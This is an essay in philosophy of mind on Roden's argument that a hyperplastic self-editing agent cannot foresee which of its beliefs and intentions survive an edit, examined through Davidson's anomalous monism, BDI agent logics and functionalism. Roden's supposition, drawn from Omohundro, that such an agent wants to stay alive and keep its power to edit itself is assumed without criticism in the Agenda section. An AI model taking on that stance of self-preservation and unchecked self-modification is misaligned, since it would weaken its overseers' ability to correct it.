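# Whether an agent that edits itself can foresee which of its beliefs and desires will survive

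## Intentional states, self-editing agents and Davidson's denial of psychophysical laws

A self-editing agent is an agent that can deliberately change its own physical structure, code or parameters. Such an agent could in principle give itself new beliefs and desires or rid itself of old ones, and it is an open question how far it could know beforehand what a given change would do to its mind. The philosopher David Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, gives a small example. An agent has some unpleasant memories that go with the taste of milk, and it would rather be without them. A human being in that position might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy. Roden's agent, which can alter any part of itself, simply finds the groups of cells and the pathways in its brain that carry the memories and cuts the link, so that milk no longer sets them off. (He uses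 "brain" loosely, for whatever system does the agent's thinking.)

The edit does what the agent wanted. But suppose the same pathways also played some part in its belief that milk turns sour in the heat, or in its intention to stop buying from a dairy that treats its cows badly. Roden thinks the agent could not have known before the edit whether that belief and that intention would survive, if a well-known view about mind and body called anomalous monism is right. Donald Davidson named the view in his 1970 essay *Mental Events*. Before turning to Roden's argument, this section explains what kind of state is at risk and then why Davidson held the view.

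### How beliefs and intentions ordinarily last

Beliefs, desires and intentions are intentional states, meaning they are about something. The belief that the shop shuts at five is about the shop. Philosophers also call them propositional attitudes, because each combines an attitude (believing, wanting, intending) with a content that a sentence can express. Davidson identifies them by the verbs that report them and by a logical oddity of those verbs. For example, someone can believe that whoever wrote *Waverley* was a Scot without believing that Walter Scott was, even though Scott wrote it. Pains and tickles have no such content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* takes them to fall outside Davidson's argument. This section therefore concerns the agent's wish to be rid of the milk memories, not their nasty feel.

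Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a neighbour takes an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. This practice would be of little use if such states came and went at random, so people rely, mostly without noticing, on rules about how long they last. Roden's rule for belief is "I will continue to hold b unless I find evidence" for something contrary to b. Similarly, an intention lasts until the person carries it out or finds a reason to give it up.

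Computer scientists who design artificial agents have written rules like these into logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out to make explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. One sort of agent in their theory is "fanatically committed": it keeps a goal until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never can. Another sort may also drop a goal when it comes to believe that some further condition, specified in advance, holds. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intentions a standing of their own beside beliefs and goals (the letters stand for belief, desire and intention) and defined types of agent by how stubbornly they hold on to them. Slightly simplified, the rule for what they call a single-minded agent is

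INTEND(◇φ) → inevitable ( INTEND(◇φ) U [ BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ) ] )

Here ◇φ means that φ comes about sooner or later, "inevitable" means on every possible future, "optional" means on at least one, and U means "until". The formula means that if the agent intends to bring φ about, then whatever happens it goes on intending this until it believes that φ is the case or no longer believes that φ is possible. The "until" is weak, so the agent may keep the intention forever, and it can drop the intention only through a change in its beliefs.

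More recently, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, model an agent as a database of beliefs and intended actions, each action with a time attached. The agent stays committed to its intentions as long as the database is coherent, meaning that the agent can believe it possible to carry out everything it intends. Their example is a household robot, Bobby, that intends to buy food and then cook. If Bobby learns that it doesn't have enough money for the food, it must drop both the intention to cook and the belief that there will be something to cook. Losing that belief may force out other intentions that depended on it. Even a long chain of losses starts from something Bobby has learned. Khan and Lespérance, in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, make the agent more conservative. When a low-priority goal conflicts with other goals or with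 what the agent knows, their agent makes the goal inactive rather than discarding it for good.

In the model of van Zee and colleagues, the database changes when a new belief or intention comes in, and rules determine what must then be given up. An agent that cuts a pathway in its own brain bypasses these rules, much as someone might open the database file and delete a row. The rule for the single-minded agent doesn't forbid this either, because it only defines a class of agents. An agent that edits away an intention while still believing the aim possible and unachieved no longer belongs to that class. The agent can therefore use the rule to predict itself only if it already knows that the edit will leave it single-minded, which is close to what it wanted to find out.

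Humans face a similar risk. A stroke can remove a belief that no argument would have changed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that, because a bodily injury can always intervene, no generalisation that mentions only mental states is free of exceptions. People get by because strokes are rare, but the self-editing agent intervenes on itself deliberately, and perhaps often. It has a reason for each edit, such as wanting to be rid of the milk memories, but that reason explains only the effect it wanted. If the edit also removes the intention about the dairy, the agent has no reason for that loss.

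Whether the intention survives the edit is a separate question from whether the agent could have foreseen the result. A belief may survive by luck when the agent could not have predicted it, and an agent may correctly predict that a belief will be lost. Whether the agent can tell afterwards is a further question. It could ask itself what it now thinks about the dairy, but it would be asking with the edited brain, and if it had also lost the memory of having the intention, it would not know that anything was missing. A list of its intentions written before the edit would help it notice a loss but not foresee one. Davidson's view bears mainly on foresight. It does not imply that beliefs are fragile, or that an agent cannot find out what it believes in the usual ways once it has finished editing.

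### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson begins from three principles that he holds to be true and that many philosophers had thought inconsistent.

According to the first, at least some mental events cause physical events or are caused by them. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions led that person to move his body in a way that caused the sinking. In perception, a physical event causes a mental one, as when an approaching ship causes a sailor to believe that a ship is approaching.

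The second principle is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. A strict law is a generalisation without exceptions, stated in the vocabulary of one closed theory such as physics. "Struck matches light" is not strict, because a match may be damp or the air may lack oxygen. A strict version would have to include everything that could prevent the flame. A strict law may give only a probability, provided that nothing could be added to the law to improve on it.

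The third principle, the anomalism of the mental, is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. This rules out strict psychophysical laws, which would link a type of physical state to a type of mental state ("whenever a brain is in state P, its owner believes that it is raining"). It also rules out strict laws that mention only mental states. The earlier point about injury is enough to show that there are no laws of this second kind, because, as Davidson puts it, too much happens to affect the mental "that is not itself a systematic part of the mental".

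Suppose rain causes a woman to believe that it is raining. By the second principle, a strict law covers what happened, but by the third, there is no strict law about rain and beliefs.

Davidson's solution is to distinguish events from their descriptions. Causation holds between particular events however we describe them, whereas a law is linguistic and covers an event only under a suitable description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bomb explosion causes a bridge to collapse and is also the day's most newsworthy event. It is then true that the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse, although nobody would look for a law connecting newsworthiness with bridges. Any strict law would apply to the two events as physics would describe them. Similarly, the woman's coming to believe that it is raining can fall under a strict law without falling under it *as*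 a belief.

This removes the contradiction, and Davidson also uses it to argue that mental events are physical. If a mental event m causes a physical event p, some strict law covers the two. The law cannot be psychological or psychophysical, since there are no strict laws of either sort, and Davidson concludes that it must be physical. So m has a physical description, and any event with a physical description is a physical event. The view is called anomalous monism. It is monism because each mental event (or at least each one with physical causes or effects) is a physical event, and it is anomalous because no strict law connects the two sorts of description. The identity holds between single events, such as this decision and that episode in this brain, but not between kinds, so another person who makes the same decision may have a quite different event in their brain. Earlier defenders of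 mind–brain identity had assumed that they would first need to discover regular correlations between kinds of mental state and kinds of brain state, whereas Davidson argues for identity from the premise that no strict correlations exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Davidson's later defences of the second principle support only laws with an "other things being equal" clause. It also argues that the step in his argument from "not mental" to "physical" depends on an assumption he has little justification for, that every physical event has a physical explanation. Most of this is not a problem for Roden, because he takes it as given that everything is physical and his argument relies on the third principle, which he openly assumes for the sake of the argument.

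### Why there should be no strict psychophysical laws

Davidson's case for the third principle starts from the behaviourists' failure to define beliefs in terms of behaviour. He asks what such a definition would look like for the belief that there is life on Mars. Perhaps a man has the belief if he produces the sound "Yes" on hearing the sound "Is there life on Mars?". But this shows nothing unless he understands English, meant to make the sound, and was answering the question. Each condition added to fill these gaps turns out to mention something mental. Davidson thinks this is no coincidence. Belief attribution is holistic, in that a belief leads to behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and with desires, and these again only in combination with others, "without limit".

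Extending the example shows how holism affects a would-be law. At noon a colleague asks Tom whether there is life on Mars, and Tom says yes. She concludes that he believes there is life on Mars. Suppose a perfect scanner records his brain state at that moment as N. In the evening she learns that the meeting rooms on his floor are named after planets, that Tom had been looking for an empty one, and that he went to try Venus straight after answering her. Over dinner he remarks that the planet Mars is surely sterile. She now has better reason to say that at noon Tom believed there were people in the room called Mars. Learning about a desire, an intention and a second belief has led her to revise the belief she attributes to him at noon, although the scanner's record of his brain state at noon is still correct.

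Tom fit the proposed law "whoever is in state N believes that there is life on Mars" at noon but was a counterexample to it by evening, though the physical description of his brain had not changed. Adding "provided he takes the question to be about the planet" could repair the law, but that condition is also mental. Davidson denies that a longer physical description would be enough, though a critic may argue that it would include the evening's evidence, which consisted of movements and sounds and so was physical too. Davidson writes that knowing the entire physical history of the world would not by itself enable someone to predict or explain a single mental event described as mental.

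His reason is that the two vocabularies answer to different standards, and he explains it by a comparison with length. Anyone who measures length has to assume that "longer than" is transitive:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

If a carpenter seems to find that rod a is longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a, he can't accept the result, because no assignment of numbers to the rods would fit it. He will suspect his method or doubt that the rods are rigid. The transitivity of "longer than" is part of what it is for things to have lengths. For Davidson, the requirement that a person be largely rational plays a similar role for beliefs. An interpreter has to look for a reading on which the person is mostly consistent and right about things, since too much confusion "leaves nothing to be confused about". As evidence comes in, she must be ready to revise her attributions so that the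 whole makes sense. Physical descriptions are not subject to that requirement. A strict psychophysical law would connect a mental term, which is subject to it, with a physical term, which isn't, and Davidson thinks no such connection could be strict while each term is applied on the basis of its own kind of evidence.

Davidson says that nothing he can offer against psychophysical laws "deserves to be called a proof". He allows that for each mental predicate there may be some long physical predicate that applies to exactly the same events, but he claims that anyone who stumbled on it would have no reason to think the correlation more than roughly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more strongly to his appeal to holism, arguing that holism cannot be what sets the mental apart because, as Davidson later admitted, it is a feature of every system of measurement. It considers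 the claim that the list of mental conditions never ends to be at best a strong intuition.

The argument then depends on rationality, and other philosophers have tried to supply the missing steps. Jaegwon Kim starts from the claim that anyone who believes p, and believes that p entails q, must also believe q, or we should not credit him with the first two beliefs. He takes this to be a necessary truth about belief. If strict laws tied each of these beliefs to a brain state, we could derive that truth from a law about brain states. But laws about brain states are contingent, so the truth about belief would be contingent too, which is a contradiction. However, Kim's argument uses the rule about p and q as a strict psychological law, and Davidson holds that there are no such laws. William Child has argued instead that the circumstances affecting what someone will think or do are too complex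 for any strict law to include. According to the encyclopedia, this is also true of the circumstances in which a match will light. The third principle is therefore influential but contested, and anything Roden concludes from it depends on its being true.

Davidson's denial is also narrower than it may sound. He accepts that there are useful rough connections between the mental and the physical. If a certain sort of mental event has usually gone with a certain sort of physical event, he writes, that is often a good reason to expect the same again, "roughly in proportion". But he denies that adding more conditions in the same terms could sharpen such a rule of thumb into an exceptionless law.

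### Supervenience

Davidson holds that the mental supervenes on the physical, so an agent's beliefs can't vary independently of its physical state, even though no strict law connects mind and brain. Supervenience means that two events alike in every physical respect are alike in every mental respect, and that nothing can change mentally without changing physically. He compares this with morality. If two acts match in every descriptive detail, one can't be right and the other wrong, yet this doesn't give anyone a definition of "right" in descriptive terms.

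Supervenience implies that if the agent with the milk memories loses its intention about the dairy, something physical in it has changed. It doesn't follow that the agent could tell from a description of the physical change which intention, if any, it would lose.

If any two agents in exactly the same physical state must share all their beliefs, then "whoever is in exactly this state believes such-and-such" looks like a psychophysical law without exceptions, which the third principle excludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several replies. Davidson suggested in one place that the mental depends on the physical only other things being equal, which would restore consistency but may be too weak to satisfy a materialist. Some of his defenders point out that the physical description in such a law would have to be so detailed that the same conditions are unlikely ever to recur,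 so the law would be useless for prediction. Others accept that the laws exist but say that nobody can state them. The encyclopedia objects that this last reply turns a thesis about the mind into one about the limits of human knowledge.

The difference between these replies matters to an agent planning an edit. A law that applies only to one exact, unrepeated brain state cannot help an agent about to enter a state that nothing has been in before, unless the agent can derive that law from a more general one. If a more general law exists and only human limitations keep people from finding it, a more capable agent might find it and foresee what its edit would do. But if Davidson is right that no such law exists, greater intelligence would not help the agent find one.

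## Roden's argument that a self-editing agent cannot foresee what it will believe or want

Davidson was writing about human beings, whose brains change slowly and mostly outside their control. Roden applies Davidson's view to an agent without these limits. The idea goes back at least to a 2013 magazine article, "Posthuman Hyperplasticity", listed in Roden's *Curriculum Vitae*, and he discusses it on pages 100 to 103 of his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). His fullest treatment is the 2015 paper with the milk example. He briefly restated the argument from a different starting point in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018).

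The argument belongs to Roden's larger project about posthumans, by which he means powerful nonhuman agents that arise from some technological process humans began. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book argues that humans might be unable to know what it would be like to be posthuman. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden opposes the view that all agents must satisfy certain conditions, which humans can work out because they are agents themselves. On that view, humans already know something about any possible posthuman agent. One such condition might be the ability to justify actions by reasons and shared norms. Roden offers the self-editing agent as a possible exception, an agent for which talk of beliefs and desires has no use.

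### What a hyperplastic agent can do

Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its physical or functional structure and remain an agent that can make more. Humans are "merely plastic". They learn and forget, and a surgeon can remove a tumour, but they cannot adjust individual connections in their own brains. A hyperplastic agent can do this anywhere in its brain, so even its most important beliefs and aims are within its reach. Roden took the idea from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an essay on the goals of generally intelligent robots.

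The definition describes what the agent has the power to do to itself while remaining an agent. It can't mean that every change within the agent's power would leave the agent intact, because an agent with full access to its own brain could presumably wreck it. Roden expects the agent to avoid edits that would kill it or end its ability to edit. The definition doesn't specify how much the agent knows about the results of its edits.

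### The argument in six steps

1. A hyperplastic agent can change any part of itself as finely as it likes and remain an agent that can do so again.
2. Each of its mental states is some physical state.
3. For each of its mental states, therefore, the agent could make some edit that would end it.
4. No law allows the agent to infer the mental result of a physical edit.
5. Rough regularities from past edits don't help, because they may stop holding once the agent's design has changed.
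6. The agent therefore cannot plan its edits in terms of what it will believe and want.

According to Davidson's monism, this agent's belief that milk turns sour in the heat is some arrangement of parts in its brain. If the agent can alter any part of itself, it can alter that arrangement, and some alterations would leave something that no longer counts as the belief. At this step, Roden needs only the claim that the agent could remove any of its beliefs, desires or intentions in this way, not that every alteration would remove one.

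Roden then says that the agent cannot reliably infer the mental outcome of an edit, because there are no psychophysical laws. He knows that a reductionist could resist this. Traditionally, psychology would reduce to physics through bridge laws, each pairing a psychological term with a physical one, and Davidson's argument rules these out. But some accounts of reduction do without bridge laws, as Roden acknowledges, citing the philosopher John Bickle, and perhaps other sciences are no better off than psychology in this respect. Roden sets these replies aside and supposes that Davidson is right, or that somebody can repair his position. He also thinks that other kinds of anti-reductionism would support his argument. Wilfrid Sellars, for example, held that physics tells us what exists, while people still understand themselves within a "space of reasons". If the norms of that space don't reduce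 to regularities in behaviour, Roden expects a similar result.

Humans have no strict laws to rely on either, yet they predict fairly well how a night's sleep or a few glasses of wine will affect their minds, using the rough regularities that Davidson accepted. The lack of strict laws therefore can't be what distinguishes the hyperplastic agent from humans, and Roden's argument depends mostly on the claim about past regularities. That claim is also his only answer to the most obvious objection, that prediction doesn't require strict laws.

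Roden accepts that rough regularities may be reliable for beings that keep much the same design throughout their lives. But he calls the hyperplastic agent "protean", because its design can keep changing. Suppose it keeps a log of its edits, and in a thousand cases cutting a link between a taste and a memory has removed an unwelcome association and left its other attitudes unchanged. Then it reorganises its memory so that one group of cells serves many memories at once. The regularities in the log were all observed under the old design. Some may still hold, but the agent can't tell from the log which ones.

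Roden says that the agent cannot assume that what held in one phase will extend into another. The agent might still make good predictions within a phase. If it altered one link a day, its design would barely change from one day to the next, and it might be able to predict well from its log for months. The argument is much stronger for an agent that redesigns itself thoroughly and often than for one that merely could.

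### The Agenda

Roden supposes that at any time the agent has an "Agenda", a list of what it wants its edits to achieve or avoid. The agent wants to stay alive and to keep its ability to edit itself, but the Agenda could otherwise contain anything. Roden asks what terms the agent could use to write this list.

Suppose one item on the agent's Agenda is "go on intending to boycott the cruel dairy". To use this item, the agent has to predict whether it would still have that intention after each possible edit. It may be able to use physics to work out what physical state an edit would produce. But according to Roden, it could not use either a law or its log to infer from that state whether it would still have the intention. By contrast, a physical description of the edited system is enough to check an item such as "keep power consumption below two hundred watts". Roden concludes that the Agenda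 "cannot be psychologically expressible" and would have to refer to states that the agent can reliably infer from its physical make-up.

With the word "expressible", Roden claims more than he has shown. The agent can state its wish about the dairy, much as someone can wish to buy the winning lottery ticket, but the wish doesn't help it choose between edits. Showing this is probably enough for Roden, since his conclusions are about what folk psychology is good for.

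### Why the ordinary rule for belief fails

People expect to keep a belief until they find evidence against it. Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent cannot expect this of itself. If B(b, t) means that the agent believes b at time t, the ordinary rule is roughly

B(b, Monday) and no evidence against b before Friday → B(b, Friday)

An agent that means to edit itself on Wednesday needs to add a condition:

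B(b, Monday) and no evidence against b before Friday and no edit before Friday that deletes b → B(b, Friday)

The longer rule is safer, but the agent can apply it only if it knows that b will survive Wednesday's edit. Strong evidence for b doesn't help, because the agent could have excellent evidence that milk turns sour in the heat and still lose that belief when the edit removes a pathway. Roden says that there could be no evidence that the belief would survive the edit. On his premises, such evidence would have to come from a law that doesn't exist or from experience with an older design.

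Predictions of behaviour fail in the same way. A woman who believes milk turns sour in the heat and wants fresh milk on Friday can predict that she will put the bottle in the fridge. A self-editing agent with the same belief and desire can't make that prediction about itself unless it knows that both will survive Wednesday's edit. Other hyperplastic agents can't predict its behaviour any better, and they may not even know that it is planning an edit.

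But if the agent makes no edits before Friday, the added condition is automatically met, and the agent can predict itself much as a human would. Roden's claim that it could not use folk psychology to predict its own behaviour is therefore too sweeping, because the claim holds only for periods that contain edits with unknown effects. An agent that edits itself every few seconds is always in such a period, but one that edits itself once a year might be able to rely on folk psychology until the next edit.

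### What becomes of folk psychology

Roden concludes that hyperplastic agents would have no use for folk psychology, an outcome he calls "instrumental elimination". Attributing beliefs to such an agent would no longer help anyone predict or understand it, though his argument allows that the agent has beliefs, and he finds no logical fault in the idea of belief. Eliminativists, by contrast, hold that folk psychology is a false theory and that beliefs don't exist. Roden's argument relies on the anti-reductionist premise that psychology doesn't reduce to physics. Philosophers usually use this premise to protect the everyday understanding of people from being replaced by science, so it is odd that here it becomes a reason why some beings would have to give that understanding up. These beings would need "an entirely different idiom" for themselves and one another. Roden says little about this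 idiom, except that it would have to describe states that they could infer from their physical constitution.

Roden also concludes that humans could not interpret hyperplastic agents. Davidson described how someone might come to understand a complete stranger from behaviour and circumstances alone, which he called radical interpretation. This depends on assuming that the stranger is largely rational, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Roden argues that the principle relies on the vocabulary of belief and desire, which is useless for hyperplastic agents, so radical interpretation of them would fail.

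This inference is too quick, because a radical interpreter never has to get from a physical description of a brain to a belief, which is the step that gave the agent trouble. She goes by what the stranger does and says, and she may know nothing about brains. Roden's paper on the philosopher Robert Brandom describes Daniel Dennett's view that something has beliefs and desires if an observer can extensively predict its behaviour by asking what it ought to believe and want, given its nature and surroundings. This test does not require any particular internal machinery, so a hyperplastic agent could pass it for as long as its behaviour went on making sense.

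Roden could do better by arguing from the failure of the rule for belief. An interpreter has to combine evidence from different times. If a stranger utters the same word in the rain on Monday and again on Thursday, she assumes that most of his beliefs have stayed as they were in between, or have changed for reasons she could discover. If a hyperplastic agent's attitudes can disappear between two observations, for no reason that its circumstances would reveal, she can't safely put the observations together. And if the agent picks its edits by purely physical criteria, there is no particular reason to expect the result to be a coherent set of beliefs. So there could well be hyperplastic agents that nobody can interpret. But whether a given agent is one of them depends on how it actually edits itself, and the bare power to do so isn't enough. (If having beliefs requires being interpretable,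 such an agent may have no beliefs to lose, which is a separate problem.)

### The stronger assumption of 2018

In the 2018 paper, Roden uses a very thin idea of an agent, as a system that maintains itself and can exploit the world to survive. He calls this capacity functional autonomy, and he arrives at the hyperplastic agent by taking it to "a monstrous limit". He likens the result to the shapeless Shoggoths in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. His definition now requires only that the agent's edits preserve its hyperplasticity. It no longer mentions the agent's agency, so it is less clear than in 2015 that the outcome would be an agent.

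The more important change is that Roden now assumes that "mental life cannot be inferred from physical facts about a creature or vice-versa". It follows almost at once that a hyperplastic agent could not tell from the physical effects of an edit what it would believe or want. It also could not rule out that an edit would delete a mental state, such as the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru or the desire to sail round the world. This version doesn't need the claim that past regularities fail when the design changes, because a log of past edits is no use if nobody can infer mental facts from physical ones.

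Roden calls this assumption modest, which is hard to accept. Many philosophers think that beliefs depend on the brain without being reducible to it, but far fewer would say that physical facts never license any conclusion about a mind. A doctor who knows that a patient is under a general anaesthetic can infer that the patient is not making a choice, without reducing choices to brain states. Roden may mean "deduced from a strict law" by "inferred". In that case the assumption is about as modest as he says, but it only repeats Davidson's denial, and the argument needs the claim about changing designs after all. The longer 2015 version of the argument is better.

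Roden defines hyperplasticity as "an ideal limit" and allows that any significant degree of it may be impossible in worlds like ours. He offers the case as "salutary not demonstrative", a warning that human ideas about agency may be too parochial to apply far beyond the human case, and he thinks the interesting question is whether anything could approach the limit. The idea of approaching a limit fits the 2015 version of the argument well. The more of its design an agent leaves alone, the better its past experience is as a guide, so its foresight should get worse gradually as it nears the limit. But the 2018 premise, taken literally, implies that an agent that could alter only a single cell would be as unable to foresee the mental effects as one that could alter everything.

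### What the milk example takes for granted

According to Roden, an agent for whom milk brings back unpleasant memories "simply needs to locate" the cells and pathways associated with them and break the link, and it could alter any of its other information or values in the same way. To do this, the agent would need to know which pathways those are, and that milk will stop bringing the memories back once it has cut them. It seems to be inferring a mental result from a physical change, which Roden goes on to say it cannot reliably do. The 2018 premise would add to the problem, because the words "or vice-versa" also rule out inferring from a memory where in the brain to look for it, although the 2018 account of hyperplasticity leaves out the milk example.

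One defence is that the definition concerns the agent's powers, not its knowledge. Someone who can press any key on a piano can, in a sense, play any melody on it, even one she doesn't know how to pick out. Likewise, the agent could cut the right link without knowing which one it was. This keeps the definition consistent with the argument. But the agent would then need luck to get rid of its milk memories, and it is hard to see how an Agenda would help an agent that needs luck even for that.

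A better defence distinguishes the state the agent wants to destroy from the states it wants to keep. The milk memories exist now, in a brain the agent can examine. It can taste some milk, observe which pathways activate, and conclude that they are involved in the memories. This relies on rough correlations, but only within a single phase of the agent's existence, which is compatible with Roden's argument. The agent can then predict by physics alone that after the cut the taste of milk will no longer activate those pathways.

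The agent's intention about the dairy is harder to keep track of. If Davidson is right about holism, whether the agent still has that intention depends on all its other attitudes and on what it goes on to do, so the agent could not find out just by inspecting the severed pathway. Even an agent that understands well what it is removing may therefore be poor at predicting what else it will lose.

If Roden takes this line, he must give up part of his conclusion. The Agenda could then contain at least some psychological items, such as "be rid of these memories", and the agent could reliably infer some mental outcomes of an edit. He could still claim that the agent can't usefully list the attitudes it wants to keep or acquire. This claim is narrower than the one he makes in 2015 but more plausible, and it is the part of his conclusion that matters to an agent with some attachment to its present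 beliefs and aims.

### From "some edit would delete it" to "no edit is safe"

The other difficulty is about what follows from the agent's power over its own beliefs. Let D(e, b) mean that edit e would delete belief b, and let K(...) mean that the agent knows something before it makes the edit. Since every mental state is physical and the agent can alter any part of itself, we have

for every b, there is some e such that D(e, b)

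But when Roden says that there could be no evidence that an edit would spare the belief, he is committed to something like

for every b and every e, not K(not D(e, b))

The first formula doesn't entail the second. For every window in a house, some throw of a stone would break it, but the owner can still know that watering the lawn won't break any of them.

Roden's best answer is that the agent's ignorance follows from his claims about laws and past regularities, not from the fact that, for each belief, some edit would end it. That fact shows only that the agent could edit away any of its beliefs. To foresee that a particular edit will spare a belief, the agent must predict a mental state from a description of a physical change, and Roden has argued that it can't do this reliably. The answer works, but it means that the deletion claim can be no more secure than his claims about laws and regularities.

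Even so, the agent can know that some edits are safe, such as replacing a worn component with an exact duplicate. Given supervenience, if the agent is physically just as it was before, it still believes what it believed, and it can know this without any law about which physical states go with which beliefs. By the same reasoning, it might store a complete record of its present state and set a timer to restore that state after a risky edit. That would not help it foresee what the edit will do, and restoring its physical state may not be enough if beliefs depend partly on a thinker's surroundings and history. The duplicate component is still a counterexample to the claim that an agent can never know that an edit will leave a belief unchanged.

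Roden could fairly reply that an agent edits itself in order to change something, and supervenience gives no measure of how small a change must be to leave a belief intact. For anything between an exact duplicate and a complete redesign, the agent must rely on rough regularities, whose reliability depends on how much the agent has changed since it observed them.

He could also retreat to a weaker claim. Roden writes in 2018 that the agent could not preclude that "some mental state would be deleted", which may mean only that it can never be sure of keeping all of them:

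for every e, not K(for every b, not D(e, b))

This could be true even if the agent knew that its belief about Lima would survive. An agent may have thousands of attitudes, including many that it has never put into words. It might be able to check the hundred it cares about most and still have no way to tell whether the rest would survive. Exact duplicates aside, the weaker claim seems quite likely to be true of a hyperplastic agent.

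But it would not make folk psychology useless. An agent that knew which of its main beliefs and aims would survive could put them on its Agenda and use them to predict what it would do. It would still have some losses it hadn't foreseen, as people do when they forget things. Roden's conclusions follow only if the agent could not tell whether even its main beliefs and aims would survive, and that would be true only if it changed so much between edits that its past experience was nearly worthless.

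## The reply that prediction does not need strict laws

Roden's agent wants to know whether its intention about the dairy will survive an edit. A forecast that was right ninety-nine times in a hundred would be good enough for most purposes, and people rely on much less accurate ones. So someone could accept everything Davidson says about strict laws and still ask why the agent can't forecast that accurately.

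### Rough generalisations and what an agent could do with them

In *Mental Events*, Davidson first suggests that psychophysical generalisations, such as those linking brain states with beliefs, resemble the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "all emeralds are grue". Something is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is grue, but this gives no reason to think the remaining emeralds are grue, since they would have to be blue. Davidson then heavily modifies the comparison to make room for the rough regularities he accepts.

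Davidson calls such generalisations "heteronomic". The evidence for one suggests that a precise law is at work, but one that people could state only in a different vocabulary. He supposes that most practical knowledge and most science are like this. He was even more explicit in "Thinking Causes" (in *Mental causation*, edited by Heil and Mele, 1993), where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts both psychological and psychophysical laws that hold other things being equal. The encyclopedia's example of a generalisation he could accept is that believing oneself pregnant causes one to stop smoking.

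Other sciences also predict without strict laws. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, holds that the laws of sciences other than basic physics typically have exceptions. One of his examples is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. It applies to exchanges of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. An economist can use the law without being able to define money in physical terms.

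Philosophers disagree about whether hedged generalisations deserve to be called laws. Earman, Roberts and Smith think it is a bad idea to admit hedged laws at all, although they agree that sciences like psychology have no strict laws. Stephen Schiffer and Fodor debated whether anything determinate makes a hedged psychological law true. The worry is that "other things being equal, people keep their beliefs" may mean only "people keep their beliefs unless they don't". Fischer, reviewing the exchange more than ten years later, finds that both positions have kept their force.

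This dispute matters to the agent mainly because it separates two kinds of loose but useful generalisation, those with a probability attached and those with what Davidson calls "generous escape clauses". "Beliefs last unless something interferes" may be true, but an edit is an interference, so the agent can't use this generalisation to predict what will survive one. It needs to know how often edits like the one it is planning have removed intentions like the one it wants to keep, whether or not the answer counts as a law.

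Take the agent's log of a thousand cuts, none of which cost it an intention. If each cut carries the same independent risk p of a loss, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^1000

which drops below 5 per cent once p is more than about 0.003. The agent can then be fairly confident that the next cut of this kind carries a risk of no more than 0.3 per cent. If being rid of the milk memories is worth g to it, and losing the intention about the dairy would cost it c, the edit is worth making when g is greater than pc. No strict law comes into this calculation.

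The forecast gets worse as the agent looks further ahead. If the risk really is 0.3 per cent for each cut, the intention has a 74 per cent chance of surviving a hundred more cuts and only a 5 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. An agent that edits itself constantly therefore needs much better evidence than one that edits itself occasionally, even if its design never changes.

Rough regularities of this kind can concern particular beliefs as well as moods or general abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that brain injury or disease can explain Capgras syndrome, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced their spouse. This connects physical damage to a belief with fairly definite content, but the connection is too crude for a surgeon to predict which belief a particular cut would remove.

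### Reading beliefs off the design

Jaegwon Kim's best-known criticism of anomalous monism is that it makes the mental irrelevant (*The myth of non-reductive materialism*, 1989). If every event already has a sufficient physical cause, the fact that one of the causes was also a desire seems to add nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson answers that physical and mental explanations serve different interests. Physics may explain why a woman's hand went up, but only her wish to greet a friend explains why she waved.

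An agent that only wants to forecast its behavior doesn't need to settle this dispute. A barometer reading is a good sign of a storm even though it doesn't cause one. The agent's intention could likewise be a good sign of what the agent will buy, even if only the intention's physical properties caused the purchase.

Kim's paper also contains a claim that is more useful to the agent, that functionalism is compatible with reducing psychology species by species. Functionalists hold that a state is a particular belief because of its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it brings about in combination with other states. The belief that milk turns sour in the heat, for example, is a state that seeing warm milk go off tends to produce, and that tends to send its owner to the fridge if she wants fresh milk. If that is right, then

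belief b survives edit e if and only if the edited system has some state that plays the role of b

and an agent that knows its own design could, in principle, work out whether the right-hand side is true. What causes what inside the edited system is a question for physics and engineering.

The same role can belong to very different physical states. Fodor thinks it increasingly likely that automata could satisfy psychological descriptions without satisfying any neurological ones, and adds that if any could, vast numbers could, because equivalent automata "can be made out of practically anything". He concludes that psychology doesn't reduce to neurology, which makes him an anti-reductionist too, but his view gives Roden much less support than Davidson's does. He thinks psychological generalisations can hold of any system with the right organisation, whatever it is made of. An agent that replaced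 its cells with chips one by one could therefore keep applying the same generalisations to itself, as long as it kept that organisation. Roden would have to rely on the other half of his definition, which lets the agent change its functional structure as well.

Kim's idea of reducing psychology species by species helps with that. The agent needs to know which states will play which roles in its next design, not a law that covers every possible believer, and it can repeat the calculation for the design after that. But in his later paper on multiple realisation, Kim complains that philosophers have not followed out the implications of the idea far enough. One implication is that if two designs produce a belief by different mechanisms, a regularity that the agent observed in the first may well fail in the second. Roden could say much the same. A functionalist agent therefore can't simply extrapolate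 from its log after a redesign, and has to start again from the new plans.

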